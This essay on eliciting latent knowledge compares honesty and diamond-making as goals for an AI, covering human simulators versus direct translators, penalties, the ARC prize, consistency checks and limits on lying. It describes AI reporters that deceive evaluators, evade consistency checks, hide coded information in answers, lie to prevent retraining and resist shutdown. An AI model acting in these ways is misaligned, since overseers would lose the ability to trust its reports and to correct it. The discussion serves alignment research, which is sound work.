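Even a perfect reporter can't correctly answer a question that has no correct answer. Christiano and colleagues contrast a clear robbery, in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, with a borderline case, in which the thief replaces it atom by atom with new carbon over many years. They set borderline cases aside and ask only that the reporter avoid clear mistakes, an aim they call narrow elicitation.

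An answer about a borderline case can still be clearly mistaken. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, but in that minute someone replaced every piece with an identical one. People might disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it would be false to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it.

A stranger example involves people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, since "miasma" is these people's word for whatever makes groups of people ill together. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the reporter should say that there was no miasma. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here and don't expect narrow elicitation to settle such cases. Saying "yes, there was miasma" may be the best available translation, but it is uncomfortably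 close to deception, because an AI that knows about viruses would be encouraging a theory it believes is false. An honest person would want to add that miasma doesn't exist, but narrow elicitation does not require the AI to do so.

Some researchers have wondered whether a reporter could reach hard cases by starting from easy ones. This would work with a method that learns from people's answers to easy cases, never says "yes" when the right answer is "no", and always gets at least one new "yes" right. Developers could keep adding the new cases to the examples and running the method again until they had found every case where the right answer was "yes", however strange.

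Perhaps no method can learn from easy examples how to answer a question like "Is the dog healthy?" truthfully in harder cases. Suppose a surgeon turned a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog would look fine but starve, because its body couldn't digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, though, is as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, the method would apparently need to know what people want from dogs and diamonds, and it isn't clear how it could learn this from easy examples.

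The argument assumes that there is a right answer in every case. If the method can stop at cases where the meaning of the question doesn't determine an answer, it can succeed without discovering people's values, and the argument is much weaker. The dog also isn't a very good example, since an animal that can't digest any available food is unhealthy in the ordinary sense of the word. An AI that knew some biology and understood the word "healthy" could work that out.

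Borderline cases affect the two goals differently. A truthful AI can do its job by saying that the answer depends on what the questioner means by "diamond". A diamond maximiser needs a number for every state it could bring about, and if some borderline material is easier to make than diamond, the maximiser has a reason to make as much of that material as possible. Designers could fix this by setting U to zero wherever the reporter labels the question unclear, provided it can identify those cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar approach to protecting people. In a good future, it would be obvious that people were alive and well, so any doubt about this would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

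### Does a model that understands language already have the translation?

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The logician Alfred Tarski made this example famous, and some philosophers have concluded that calling a sentence true adds nothing to the sentence.

If they are right, truth may pose far fewer problems than Soares suggests. Understanding the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" includes knowing what would make it true. A model that understands the sentence can compare that condition with its picture of the world, without a separate definition of truth. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If they have learned what people mean by it, they may already contain the translation that designers are looking for.

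Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, describes a way to build on this in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. His model would represent the world using variables that each get their meaning from a text description. There are far too many possible descriptions for the model to see them all in training, but he expects it to generalise to properties it has never seen, because language can express those too. He thinks language models already do something like this.

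This is a good reply to the claim that designers must define truth *in addition to* everything else, but it applies equally to diamonds. If the model already connects the word "diamond" to the right part of its world-model, designers who want diamonds can try to use that connection too. The reply may show that ontology identification is easier than it looked, but it doesn't show that truth is an easier goal than diamonds. It also doesn't address Soares's other worries about honesty, such as misleading people by leaving things out.

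A model can also have the right translation without using it, just as a fluent interpreter can still tell her employer what he wants to hear. *Astral Codex Ten* points out that even if a language model repeats the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, it would probably also predict that the author of a text about whether the superstition is true will say it isn't. In some sense, then, the model already has a concept of truth. *Astral Codex Ten* suggests that asking such a model to tell the truth might work, though that would depend on the model having learned to respond to the request correctly.

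Christiano and colleagues allow for all of this. They count an imaginary case against a training method only if the model understands the question, and they accept as sufficient evidence of understanding an ability to predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question. The reporter they worry about most still gives wrong answers, because it reports what a person watching the video would believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates for current language models the hypothesis that a model may track the truth internally while its outputs fit what its evaluator can observe.

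### Many interpretations fit the same answers

It is also hard to establish that a model understands words in the intended way. Many interpretations of the predictor's internal state may make all the developers' training answers true. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, which can even be one where every word refers to a number. Requiring only that the answers be true is therefore a weak constraint on the interpretation.

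For example, suppose that the predictor represents a diamond in a vault and an egg in a kitchen, and the training answers are "the diamond is in the vault" and "the egg is in the kitchen". Here are two interpretations that make both sentences true:

| Word | Intended interpretation | Scrambled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "diamond" | the diamond | the egg |
| "vault" | the vault | the kitchen |
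| "egg" | the egg | the diamond |
| "kitchen" | the kitchen | the vault |

As long as the egg stays in the kitchen, a reporter that uses the scrambled interpretation will keep answering that the diamond is in the vault, even after someone steals the diamond.

The rule about snow doesn't help developers choose between the interpretations. Under the scrambled interpretation, it still holds that "The diamond is in the vault" is true if and only if the diamond is in the vault, because the words change meaning on both sides of the rule. Someone who already understands a language can use the rule to learn how the word "true" works, but developers can't use it to find out what a model's words refer to.

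More sentences, such as "Eggs break more easily than diamonds when dropped", would rule out this particular scrambling. Developers can also prefer simple interpretations, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives some reason to expect that natural categories such as diamond will have a counterpart in the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues think the correct translation might be obvious once found, like the solution to a puzzle, but they can't say in general how people would recognise it. They also warn that if the translation is very complicated, a reporter could easily invent the structure people are hoping to find.

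*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) identifies a case where the ambiguity disappears. It assumes that each human concept is a weighted sum of features in the AI's model. Under that assumption, if the examples that people understand are varied enough, only one answer is possible for each remaining example.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the reporter calculates

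answer = w₁ × (diamond is present) + w₂ × (camera shows a diamond),

where each feature is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and an answer of 1 means that the diamond is there. If the training examples include only honest footage, the two features always agree. The examples then require w₁ + w₂ = 1 but don't determine either weight, so the reporter could rely entirely on the camera. One example of an obvious fake, where the camera shows a diamond but people know that it has gone, requires w₂ = 0 and therefore w₁ = 1.

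It is harder to rule out another feature, whether someone watching the video would conclude that the diamond was there. This feature has the same value as "diamond is present" in every example that watchers can label correctly from the video, including those with obvious fakes, so these examples give a reporter no basis for choosing between the two features.

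## Would training produce an honest answerer or an imitator of human judges?

If a reporter has learned only what someone watching the video would conclude, it can answer every training question correctly and still fail to report a theft. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter a human simulator. It takes the video that the predictor forecasts, works out what a person would believe after watching it, and gives that as its answer. Developers instead want a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents about the room into human terms.

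To compare the two, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables (such as whether the camera is working) and the probabilities that link them. The direct translator calculates the person's variables from the predictor's. The human simulator repeats the person's reasoning, using only the actions and the video. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

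| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from someone watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake video | No | Yes | Yes (wrong), or no label |

Developers can check the first two cases, but the reporters give the same answers there and so get the same score. In the third case, developers must either leave the example out or risk giving it a wrong label that rewards the simulator. If they leave it out, the outcome depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

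### Why training might produce honesty

Paul Christiano had described both possibilities earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagines training an AI to do a task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The developers train it only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that it will answer harder ones honestly too. For example, if the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell them so, and if it expects the merger because it has inferred that the companies' executives are in talks, it should tell them that too.

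Training might produce an honest answerer because honest answering is natural for the AI to learn. The AI needs a model of the world for its task anyway, and there may be a simple way to put that model's contents into words. After seven years of discussing alignment with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find a way to get sufficiently intelligent models to generalise like this.

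Predicting what a person would say may be as natural for an AI as answering honestly, especially if its task already involves predicting people. Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour prediction. First, if the people who write the training answers make predictable mistakes, a model that copies the mistakes will score better than an honest one. Second, an AI that can already predict people can reuse that ability, whereas it may need to learn a new one to put its own model of the world into words.

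A newsletter summary posted under the essay adds another problem. An AI might translate what it knows into human concepts before working out an answer, and so lose any information those concepts leave out. The summary's example is a robot hand that only looked as if it was grasping an object.

Even with a different scoring rule, a model could learn to do whatever gets a good score, and it would then answer badly wherever people can't tell good answers from bad ones. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole approach for reasons like these. Christiano said he disagreed with them mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

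### Could better training questions separate the two?

Developers could look for questions where somebody knows the truth but a person watching the video would get it wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while a viewer considers only three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer will get this question wrong, and a direct translator will get it right.

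But so will a simulator that imitates a more thorough viewer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. It can match every label the operator provides, except where the predictor misses the trick, and in those cases the translator fails too. But it will miss an attack that relies on something no person understands, such as an obscure fact about transistors.

AI assistants could teach people more science so that they would understand such attacks. Christiano and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that the assistants would be trustworthy, but worry that developing them would take too many resources. Gradient descent might give a model some knowledge using far fewer resources than any process people can follow. For instance, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more resources to train than a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the protein's shape. A simulator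 could then imitate the best-informed person that the developers have the resources to produce, and still miss some tampering.

People could instead use whatever model of the world gradient descent produces when optimising for prediction. But this model might not contain anything they recognise as a diamond, so they would again have to translate between its concepts and their own.

Better questions make a simulator more accurate, perhaps accurate enough for some uses. But they don't guarantee that training will produce a translator, because a good enough model of how people produce the labels will also fit the labels.

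### How many bits does each reporter need?

Training could still produce a translator if it favours simple reporters and the translator is simpler than an imitator of human judges. Developers can encourage simplicity by penalising complexity in the training score.

One way to measure a reporter's complexity is to count the bits (yes-or-no choices) needed to specify it. At first sight, a translator should need fewer than a simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, including their concepts, how these affect one another, and how to reason from a video to a conclusion. The translator only needs a map from the predictor's variables to each human concept.

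The human model has a fixed size, though, while the map can grow with the predictor. A map for answering how many people are in a room might be short if the predictor represents solid objects, but it may have to be longer for molecules, longer still for atoms, and even longer for fields.

Made-up numbers can illustrate where the preference reverses. Suppose people use 1,000 concepts, specifying how each one relates to the others takes 50 bits, and specifying how people reason with them takes another 10,000 bits. The simulator needs 1,000 × 50 + 10,000 = 60,000 bits. Suppose also that the map for each concept needs 20 bits for every layer of description between that concept and the predictor's variables. Anything both reporters need, such as the ability to understand the question, cancels out.

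| Layers of description | Translator | Simulator | Which is simpler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 bits | 60,000 bits | Translator |
| 2 | 40,000 bits | 60,000 bits | Translator |
| 3 | 60,000 bits | 60,000 bits | Neither |
| 4 | 80,000 bits | 60,000 bits | Simulator |

The translator is simpler as long as the average map takes fewer than 60 bits.

Developers can raise this threshold by training a reporter to answer only one question, such as "Is there a diamond in the room?" The translator then needs only one map. Christiano and colleagues think the simulator would still need the entire human model to answer well, so in this example the translator would be simpler as long as its map took fewer than 60,000 bits. But they reject the method as a worst-case solution, because nothing guarantees that the map will stay below any particular size.

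The threshold falls if the simulator doesn't have to build its own model of humans. A predictor that forecasts videos of people must already model people to some extent. If the simulator could locate and use that model with just 1,000 bits, a translator for all 1,000 concepts would be simpler only if the average map took less than one bit. Christiano and colleagues still focus on simulators that build their own model. A reporter that was prevented from borrowing the predictor's model could still build one, and that could be simpler than translating.

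The same reversal happens in their toy universe, the Game of Life. As the objects its inhabitants recognise get larger, the translator has to store larger patterns of cells, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator only needs to store how the objects behave, which should take less and less space by comparison.

Christiano was unsure about the simplicity argument. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), he points out that the human model and the AI's model describe the same world and should make similar predictions in ordinary situations, so knowing the AI's model makes the human model easier to specify. The translator needs a map from states of the AI's model to states of the human model, while the simulator needs the human model itself. The simplicity argument should therefore compare the bits needed to specify the map with the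 *extra* bits needed to specify the human model once the AI's model is known.

He suspects that W needs fewer. People may have arrived at their model largely by looking for simple ones that fit their experience, so a search that favors simplicity should find that model fairly easily, and there is no similar reason to expect it to find c. But he calls the whole argument "kind of shaky" and recommends testing it on specific examples. Counting bits is only a rough guide to what gradient descent will find, so we can't tell from the numbers above which reporter real training would produce.

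### What happens if some labels are wrong?

The examples so far have assumed that every label in the training set is right. Suppose instead that developers collect 10,000 yes-or-no labels, and that 1% are wrong in ways that a model of the labellers could predict. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the translator fails to match the 100 wrong ones and has to treat them as noise.

The two costs can be compared in bits. Recording which labels are wrong takes, on average, H(p) bits per label, where p is the error rate and

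H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This quantity is called the entropy. For p = 0.01 it is about 0.0808, so the simulator saves roughly 10,000 × 0.0808 = 808 bits.

That wouldn't matter much in the two-layer case above, where the translator is 20,000 bits simpler. But the saving grows with the number of labels, while the translator's advantage stays the same. At the same error rate, the simulator's saving would match that advantage at about 250,000 labels and reach about 80,800 bits at a million. If developers keep collecting labels of the same quality, the saving eventually exceeds the translator's advantage, however simple the translator is.

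Only predictable errors have this effect. If labellers sometimes press the wrong key at random, neither reporter can predict these mistakes, so they lower both reporters' scores equally.

A similar problem can arise if the reporter has to match the wording of correct answers. A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* noted that most questions have many correct answers, and that guessing which one a person would write requires a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. Christiano agreed that this needed fixing and proposed penalising an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than another, so that an honest answer would not be penalised for unusual wording.

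Christiano and colleagues adopt this idea and suggest several others. Developers could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and discard the label if the person who gave it is no longer confident. They could identify and recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing situations. They could also find ways to train with less data, since a reporter that needs only 10,000 labels can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But some shortcuts could backfire, because a reporter that learns faster by sharing parts of the predictor might also reuse the predictor's model of people.

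Yudkowsky had emphasized errors in the data more. Christiano and colleagues treat them as a secondary problem, because there are many promising ways to reduce them and because even perfect labels would not distinguish the two reporters. They also argue that if training favoured the translator with perfect labels, it would still do so with few enough mistakes. The calculation above gives the same result, but only if the number of mistakes stays small as the dataset grows, which requires the error rate to fall.

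### Can developers penalise the simulator in other ways?

Developers might be able to favour the translator by penalising slow reporters, even though simplicity doesn't separate it from the simulator. A simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion for every question, whereas a translator can use reasoning that the predictor has already done. The penalty fails if the training questions require little reasoning, because the simulator's work then stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator may have to check more variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10 trillion variables.

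Harder questions would help only if they slowed the simulator more than the translator. An encrypted message, for example, could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a set of questions that would work, and they find this approach more hopeful than the simplicity penalty.

A related idea is to penalise reporters for using variables that the predictor calculates late. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips after the thief has gone. If the predictor works through events in order, a translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has calculated it, but a simulator also needs the later calculation of the rip, because the rip affects what viewers will believe.

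A more careful thief reverses this. They first make sure that the camera will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then work out that viewers will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the diamond will be safe. The fastest reporter says "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

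Developers could also exploit the fact that a translator is specific to one predictor. A translator might check whether the predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th, which would be meaningless in a different predictor, whereas a simulator works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising reporters that work with many predictors. They reason that a translator's map also contains information about the predictor. If that information can help to specify the predictor, describing the map and the predictor together takes fewer bits than describing them separately.

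But a simulator could escape the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and answering nonsense when attached to any other. This takes few extra bits if the predictor is large but simple to describe, such as one that applies a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, by a researcher who worked with Christiano on a similar proposal, also reports many problems and ways to patch some of them.

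Finally, people could look for suspicious patterns across a reporter's answers. Suppose that repeatedly accessing a certain part of the computer's memory helps to corrupt the camera, and that the predictor has learned this but people haven't. When these accesses occur, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would give each explanation a 1% chance, so the simulator gives the two equal probability when it forecasts a video of a safe diamond. Overall, it reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe.

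An imitator of human judges gives almost no chance that both events happened, because either alone would explain the video, whereas they would occur together about 6% of the time if they were independent. A translator's answers don't have this pattern, so developers could penalise reporters whose answers do.

A more sophisticated simulator could anticipate the check and adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would need information about where people's expectations are wrong, but it might get that from a model only slightly larger than the human one, without running the whole predictor. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think there may be a consistency check that makes honest translation take much less computation than cheating.

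### The 2022 prize

*ELK prize results* (2022) reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals after inviting other people to suggest solutions. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The judges gave prizes to proposals that they thought overcame all the counterexamples listed so far, but they had new counterexamples to the winning ideas, so a prize did not mean that a proposal had solved the problem.

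The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers helped another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state, since true answers should be especially informative. But a reporter could also convey information by varying its phrasing according to a code. If developers prevented this, it could put the code in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It could still do this if the questions were restricted to the vault, because whenever tampering is possible, many facts about the room can't be determined from the video.

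Another winner proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a film of the untouched room, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each attempt after that. On the tenth attempt, the cover goes up between two frames, so no viewer can notice it. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a translator would describe them similarly, whereas a simulator would say that the diamond is gone after the ninth and safe after the tenth.

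Christiano had found a similar idea appealing in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, but couldn't see how to make it work. It is hard to define a slight change in the world. Changes in the predictor's internal state would be a poor measure if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, because inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning. A truthful reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly, and the rule would penalise it.

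A third proposal was to train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. Translation might be the simplest strategy for the first predictor, and each later translator might need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center compares this to the common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a bigger change.

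In the counterexample, a predictor develops a second way of forecasting events and gradually comes to rely on it. Even while the new method has little influence, the reporter needs a completely new mapping to translate it. It could be simpler for the reporter to translate only what the predictor knows in the old way and simulate people's beliefs about the rest. An AI could therefore start with an honest reporter and end up with a partly dishonest one, without any sudden change in its abilities.

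### How likely is this in practice?

These counterexamples don't show that training will probably produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation where it fails, even an unlikely one. They use this standard because they worry that a method could work on AI of roughly human ability but fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find a replacement. That is a good reason to look for stronger methods, but it isn't evidence that the simple method would fail. They consider it "prima facie plausible" that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly.

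They were also fairly hopeful about finding a solution. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method could work even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Several of their methods seemed able to defeat the simplest kind of simulator, so they were no longer sure that the problem involved any fundamental difficulty, rather than just a series of technical ones.

If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train a variety of reporters using different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* reporter's answers indicated tampering. If the answers conflicted, the most likely explanation would be that the reporters giving reassuring answers were simulating people. Developers would then need only one reporter to detect each problem, but they would lose this protection if training rewarded reporters for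 raising alarms or for giving different answers from one another.

They thought this could plausibly work for straightforward translation between two models. But they expected it would almost certainly fail for large enough models that had learned to do their own optimisation, for example by training smaller models internally. So even their practical forecast was pessimistic about the very capable AI that concerns Soares.

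### Does diamond do any better?

An AI that learns to make diamonds from human labels faces the same ambiguity. It gets no reward for obvious glass, but it gets one for real diamonds and for any fake that the labellers can't detect. It may therefore learn to make whatever people will *call* a diamond. Undetected fakes in the training data would favour this wrong goal, just as wrong labels favour the human simulator.

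On the simplicity argument, diamond has an advantage over honesty about everything, because the AI needs a map for only one concept. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately unrealistic example of how short that map's description might be. If a predictor represents the world as quarks, the reporter could specify diamond only as some rare arrangement of quarks that is hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle. A search could then find the arrangement that fits, and everything else people know about diamonds would help confirm it. But the search would have to exclude "whatever people would call a diamond", which may fit the same facts.

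But a reporter that only answers "Is this a diamond?" needs the same map, so it has the same advantage. The advantage comes from dealing with one concept instead of a thousand, not from the goal being physical.

It may also be smaller than in the earlier numbers, which are based on the assumption that a simulator needs a complete human model. That might be nearly true if expert jewellers spend a week testing each stone. If a labeller only glances at it, "clear and sparkly" may predict the label well enough, and this is probably simpler than a map to carbon atoms and their bonds. Using an instrument instead of a person would reduce errors, but the AI might learn the equally simple goal of getting the right reading. Christiano argues similarly about honesty in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that a more complex process of gathering evidence is harder to imitate,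 although he suspects that simple ways to imitate it would often remain.

Neither making diamonds nor being honest about diamonds is the easier goal to give an AI. Both require the AI to use the same concept, and in both cases it can go wrong by substituting the labeller's opinion for the facts. Honesty on every subject looks harder than either, since it could require a separate translation for each concept. But if one way of translating works for most concepts, extending honesty from diamonds to everything else might add very little difficulty.

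## What about honesty could make it easier or harder to instil and keep?

So far, this report has treated honesty like any other concept that an AI might learn correctly or replace with a proxy. But Soares allowed that truthfulness could have some property that helps it last, and there are several candidates. A property counts in honesty's favour here only if it helps honesty more than it would help the goal of making diamonds.

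### A concept that AI learns early

Human writing is full of people telling lies, suspecting them and admitting to them, so a model that learns to predict it needs some idea of what honesty is. Joe Carlsmith finds this encouraging in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which is partly a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with evolution. Carlsmith replies that evolution couldn't aim people directly at spreading their genes because, until recently, nobody had that concept. An AI will probably have the concept of honesty long before its training ends, so its motives can form around it. Carlsmith admits that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it, and claims only that early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape what the AI wants.

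An AI can also learn what a diamond is from the same writing, and Turner's plan for training a diamond-maker relies on this. What the AI learns there about honesty doesn't quite fit its own case. Evans and colleagues point out that GPT-3 did not learn to say "I don't know" at the right moments, because the people who wrote those words knew different things from GPT-3. An honest AI has to apply the concept of honesty to its own beliefs, whereas what counts as a diamond doesn't depend on who is looking for it.

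### Training in every subject

Honesty comes up whenever somebody asks a question, so developers can reward it in chemistry, tax law, football results or any other subject where they know the answers. This variety should eliminate many proxies. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule such as "repeat what textbooks tend to say" has a 50% chance of fitting all the training answers in any one subject, independently of the others. Training on ten subjects would then rule out all but (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of such rules. Developers can vary the tasks for a diamond-maker too, but every task still has to involve diamonds.

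The rule "say whatever the person checking will accept" fits all ten subjects, because somebody checked the answers in every one. Adding an eleventh subject would not rule it out.

Developers could ask about things that nobody knows yet, such as next month's weather, and score the answers once the outcomes are known. The AI couldn't do well by copying what the checkers believed when they asked. But it could still do well by predicting what they would later believe, and those beliefs would be wrong in just the cases that matter most, such as a theft that nobody ever discovers.

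Variety may not be enough even without this problem. Evans and colleagues thought that a model of GPT-3's generation, trained for truthfulness mainly on scholarly questions about politics, might fail when the subject changed to number theory or the tone to that of a Twitter argument. They expected more advanced systems to handle such changes better, but those systems will also say things that people can't check. Evans and colleagues compare the people checking them to a hunter-gatherer judging whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. One proposal is to give a person many copies of the current AI as assistants, train the next AI to imitate that person's verdicts, and repeat. Nobody has shown that the verdicts would stay reliable over many rounds.

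### Statements that have to agree with one another

A lie about the vault can conflict with other things the AI says. If the AI claims that the diamond never moved, it may also have to explain why the scale under the pedestal showed a drop in weight. To stay consistent, it has to work out what else would be true if the lie were true, and make its other answers match. An AI that reports its beliefs will be about as consistent as those beliefs are, without this extra work.

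Evans and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions to catch an AI's innocent mistakes, since conflicting answers would show the user that something was wrong. The same method could expose lies. If each follow-up question has an independent 10% chance of revealing a contradiction in a false story, twenty questions will reveal at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Developers who penalised contradictions would then discourage the AI from learning to lie.

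But a more capable liar will slip up less often, so this protection weakens as the AI improves. If the chance of a slip falls to 0.1% per question, twenty questions will expose only about 2% of false stories. A false story can also be perfectly consistent. The human simulator, for example, always describes a single coherent world, the one viewers believe in. Consistency also helps expose fake diamonds, because a convincing fake has to match a real stone in hardness, density and how well it conducts heat.

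### Statements are easier to watch than other actions

Evans and colleagues argue in their appendix that monitoring an AI for truthfulness is easier than monitoring it for safety in general. An AI might be flying a swarm of drones, managing a city's power grid or making all of a high-frequency trading firm's trades, and people might need a second sophisticated AI to tell whether it was doing so safely. Statements, by contrast, are a small and distinctive part of what an AI can do. They also have to be in languages that people understand, and people can't learn new languages quickly.

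Fairly simple software can pick out the statements in an AI's output, turn speech and images into text, sort the text by topic and compare some of it with trusted sources. Developers can then pay people to check the statements that make sense out of context. Evans and colleagues think this would catch many severe falsehoods, though it wouldn't reliably establish that an AI was truthful. An AI built to make diamonds, by contrast, could start to go wrong in any of its actions, from designing a furnace to negotiating for electricity. So developers might notice a lapse in truthfulness sooner and correct it while they still could.

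However, finding a statement is much easier than checking whether it is false, which can be as hard as any question in science. A jeweller, by contrast, can test most finished stones quickly. Evans and colleagues warn that an AI that talks to each user separately could also lie to the people who know least about a subject while telling experts the truth, so nobody able to spot the lie would hear it.

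An AI can deceive without stating anything. If it feeds a false video to the vault's camera, it is dishonest in the sense used here, because it is trying to make the owners believe something false. Developers who want an honest AI therefore have to monitor much more than its language.

### A limit on acts

A diamond maximiser compares the futures it could bring about and prefers the one with the most diamond. Honesty can work differently. Carlsmith describes an agent that asks about each option, "does this action involve lying?" If the answer is yes, it rejects the option. It then chooses among the remaining actions on other grounds. If G is whatever else the AI is trying to achieve, the two kinds of AI choose as follows:

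- Diamond maximiser: out of all possible actions, take the one with the highest expected amount of diamond.
- AI with a limit on lying: out of the actions that involve no lie, take the one with the highest expected G.

An AI with this limit would tell the truth even when lying once would mean it told fewer lies overall. Suppose its operators plan to retrain it as a salesman, after which it will tell five lies, and it could prevent the retraining by lying to them once today. It would tell the truth and let the retraining go ahead, whereas an AI that wanted to minimise its lies would tell the one lie.

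The limit also gives the AI no reason to seek power. More energy and machinery would help a diamond maximiser make more diamond, but they wouldn't make it easier for an AI to refrain from lying now. Designers lose this benefit if they turn honesty into a quantity to maximise. An AI that maximises the number of truths it tells has a physical goal, because each telling is a physical event that uses matter and energy. It might cover the planet with loudspeakers that repeat simple truths, such as that two and two make four. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since it would tell no truths after that.

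| The AI's aim | Would it lie once to prevent five later lies? | Can it succeed by saying nothing? | Does the aim give it a reason to seek power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell no lie now | No | Yes | No |
| Minimise its lies over time | Yes | Only if it can stay silent for good | Yes, to prevent retraining |
| Maximise truths told | If that led to more truths | No | Yes |
| Maximise diamond | If that led to more diamond | No | Yes |

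Carlsmith also suspects that a limit can work with a less accurate concept. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes only a fairly good idea of what cats look like. Creating the most catlike image possible pushes that idea to an extreme, where small errors matter more. He imagines an AI guided by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such an AI could still behave honestly in every situation it actually meets, just as two honest people might disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and both still deserve trust. Even if the AI did go wrong, the most schmonest action available needn't involve taking over the world. This is Carlsmith's current guess, and he is open to arguments against it.

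The drawback is that an AI can obey a limit on what it says by staying silent. Evans and colleagues hope that refusing to answer follow-up questions would look so suspicious that most AIs would answer them. But developers also want AIs to withhold some information, such as how to build a weapon, so an AI may have a legitimate reason to refuse. *A tension between two prosaic alignment subgoals* adds that making AIs honest conflicts with making them withhold dangerous information, because a technique that reliably makes an AI report what it believes could also extract that information.

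Designers can ask an AI for answers without making it a truth maximiser. Carlsmith thinks an AI should follow instructions the way it refrains from lying. It should ask whether *this* action does what the instructions say, rather than try to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime. "Answer the question I just asked" is an instruction of this kind, but so is "make me ten diamonds", and designers could therefore give a modest diamond-maker much the same protection. Much of honesty's advantage here comes from comparing a limit on how an AI acts with a goal that it maximises, and would disappear if both goals took the same form.

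### Misleading people with true statements

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and placed a screen showing the untouched room in front of the camera. The owner asks whether the diamond is safe. The AI, which knows about the theft, replies, "The camera shows the diamond on its pedestal, and no alarm has gone off."

Both parts of the reply are true, so it passes a test that checks only for false statements. It is still dishonest if the AI gave it to make the owner believe the diamond was there. An AI that knew nothing about the theft could innocently use the same words. To tell the two replies apart, we need to know what the owner will infer and what the AI is trying to do. This is part of what Soares means when he complains that truth, unlike diamond, involves the listener's state of mind.

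The owner can ask a more direct question, such as "Is the diamond itself on the pedestal?" The AI then has to tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Evans and colleagues call this approach truthfulness amplification and suggest some questions that would work on almost any topic. A user could ask whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind, or whether a trusted firm of auditors would judge that the AI had been misleading.

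These questions help as long as the research or the auditors would uncover the deception. But if the screen would fool the auditors too, the AI can truthfully answer that they wouldn't find the conversation misleading. A human simulator can answer correctly without revealing the theft, because the question is about what people would conclude.

Soares also worries about what the AI may leave out. It might know millions of facts about the room, too many for the owner to make sense of, so it has to choose which to report. Evans and colleagues note that an AI could deceive people by selectively sharing the consequences of its actions. If a plan keeps the diamond in the vault by filling the building with poisonous gas, an honest adviser would mention the gas even if the owner asked only about the diamond. Knowing what to mention requires a fairly good idea of what people care about, which a diamond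 maximiser doesn't need.

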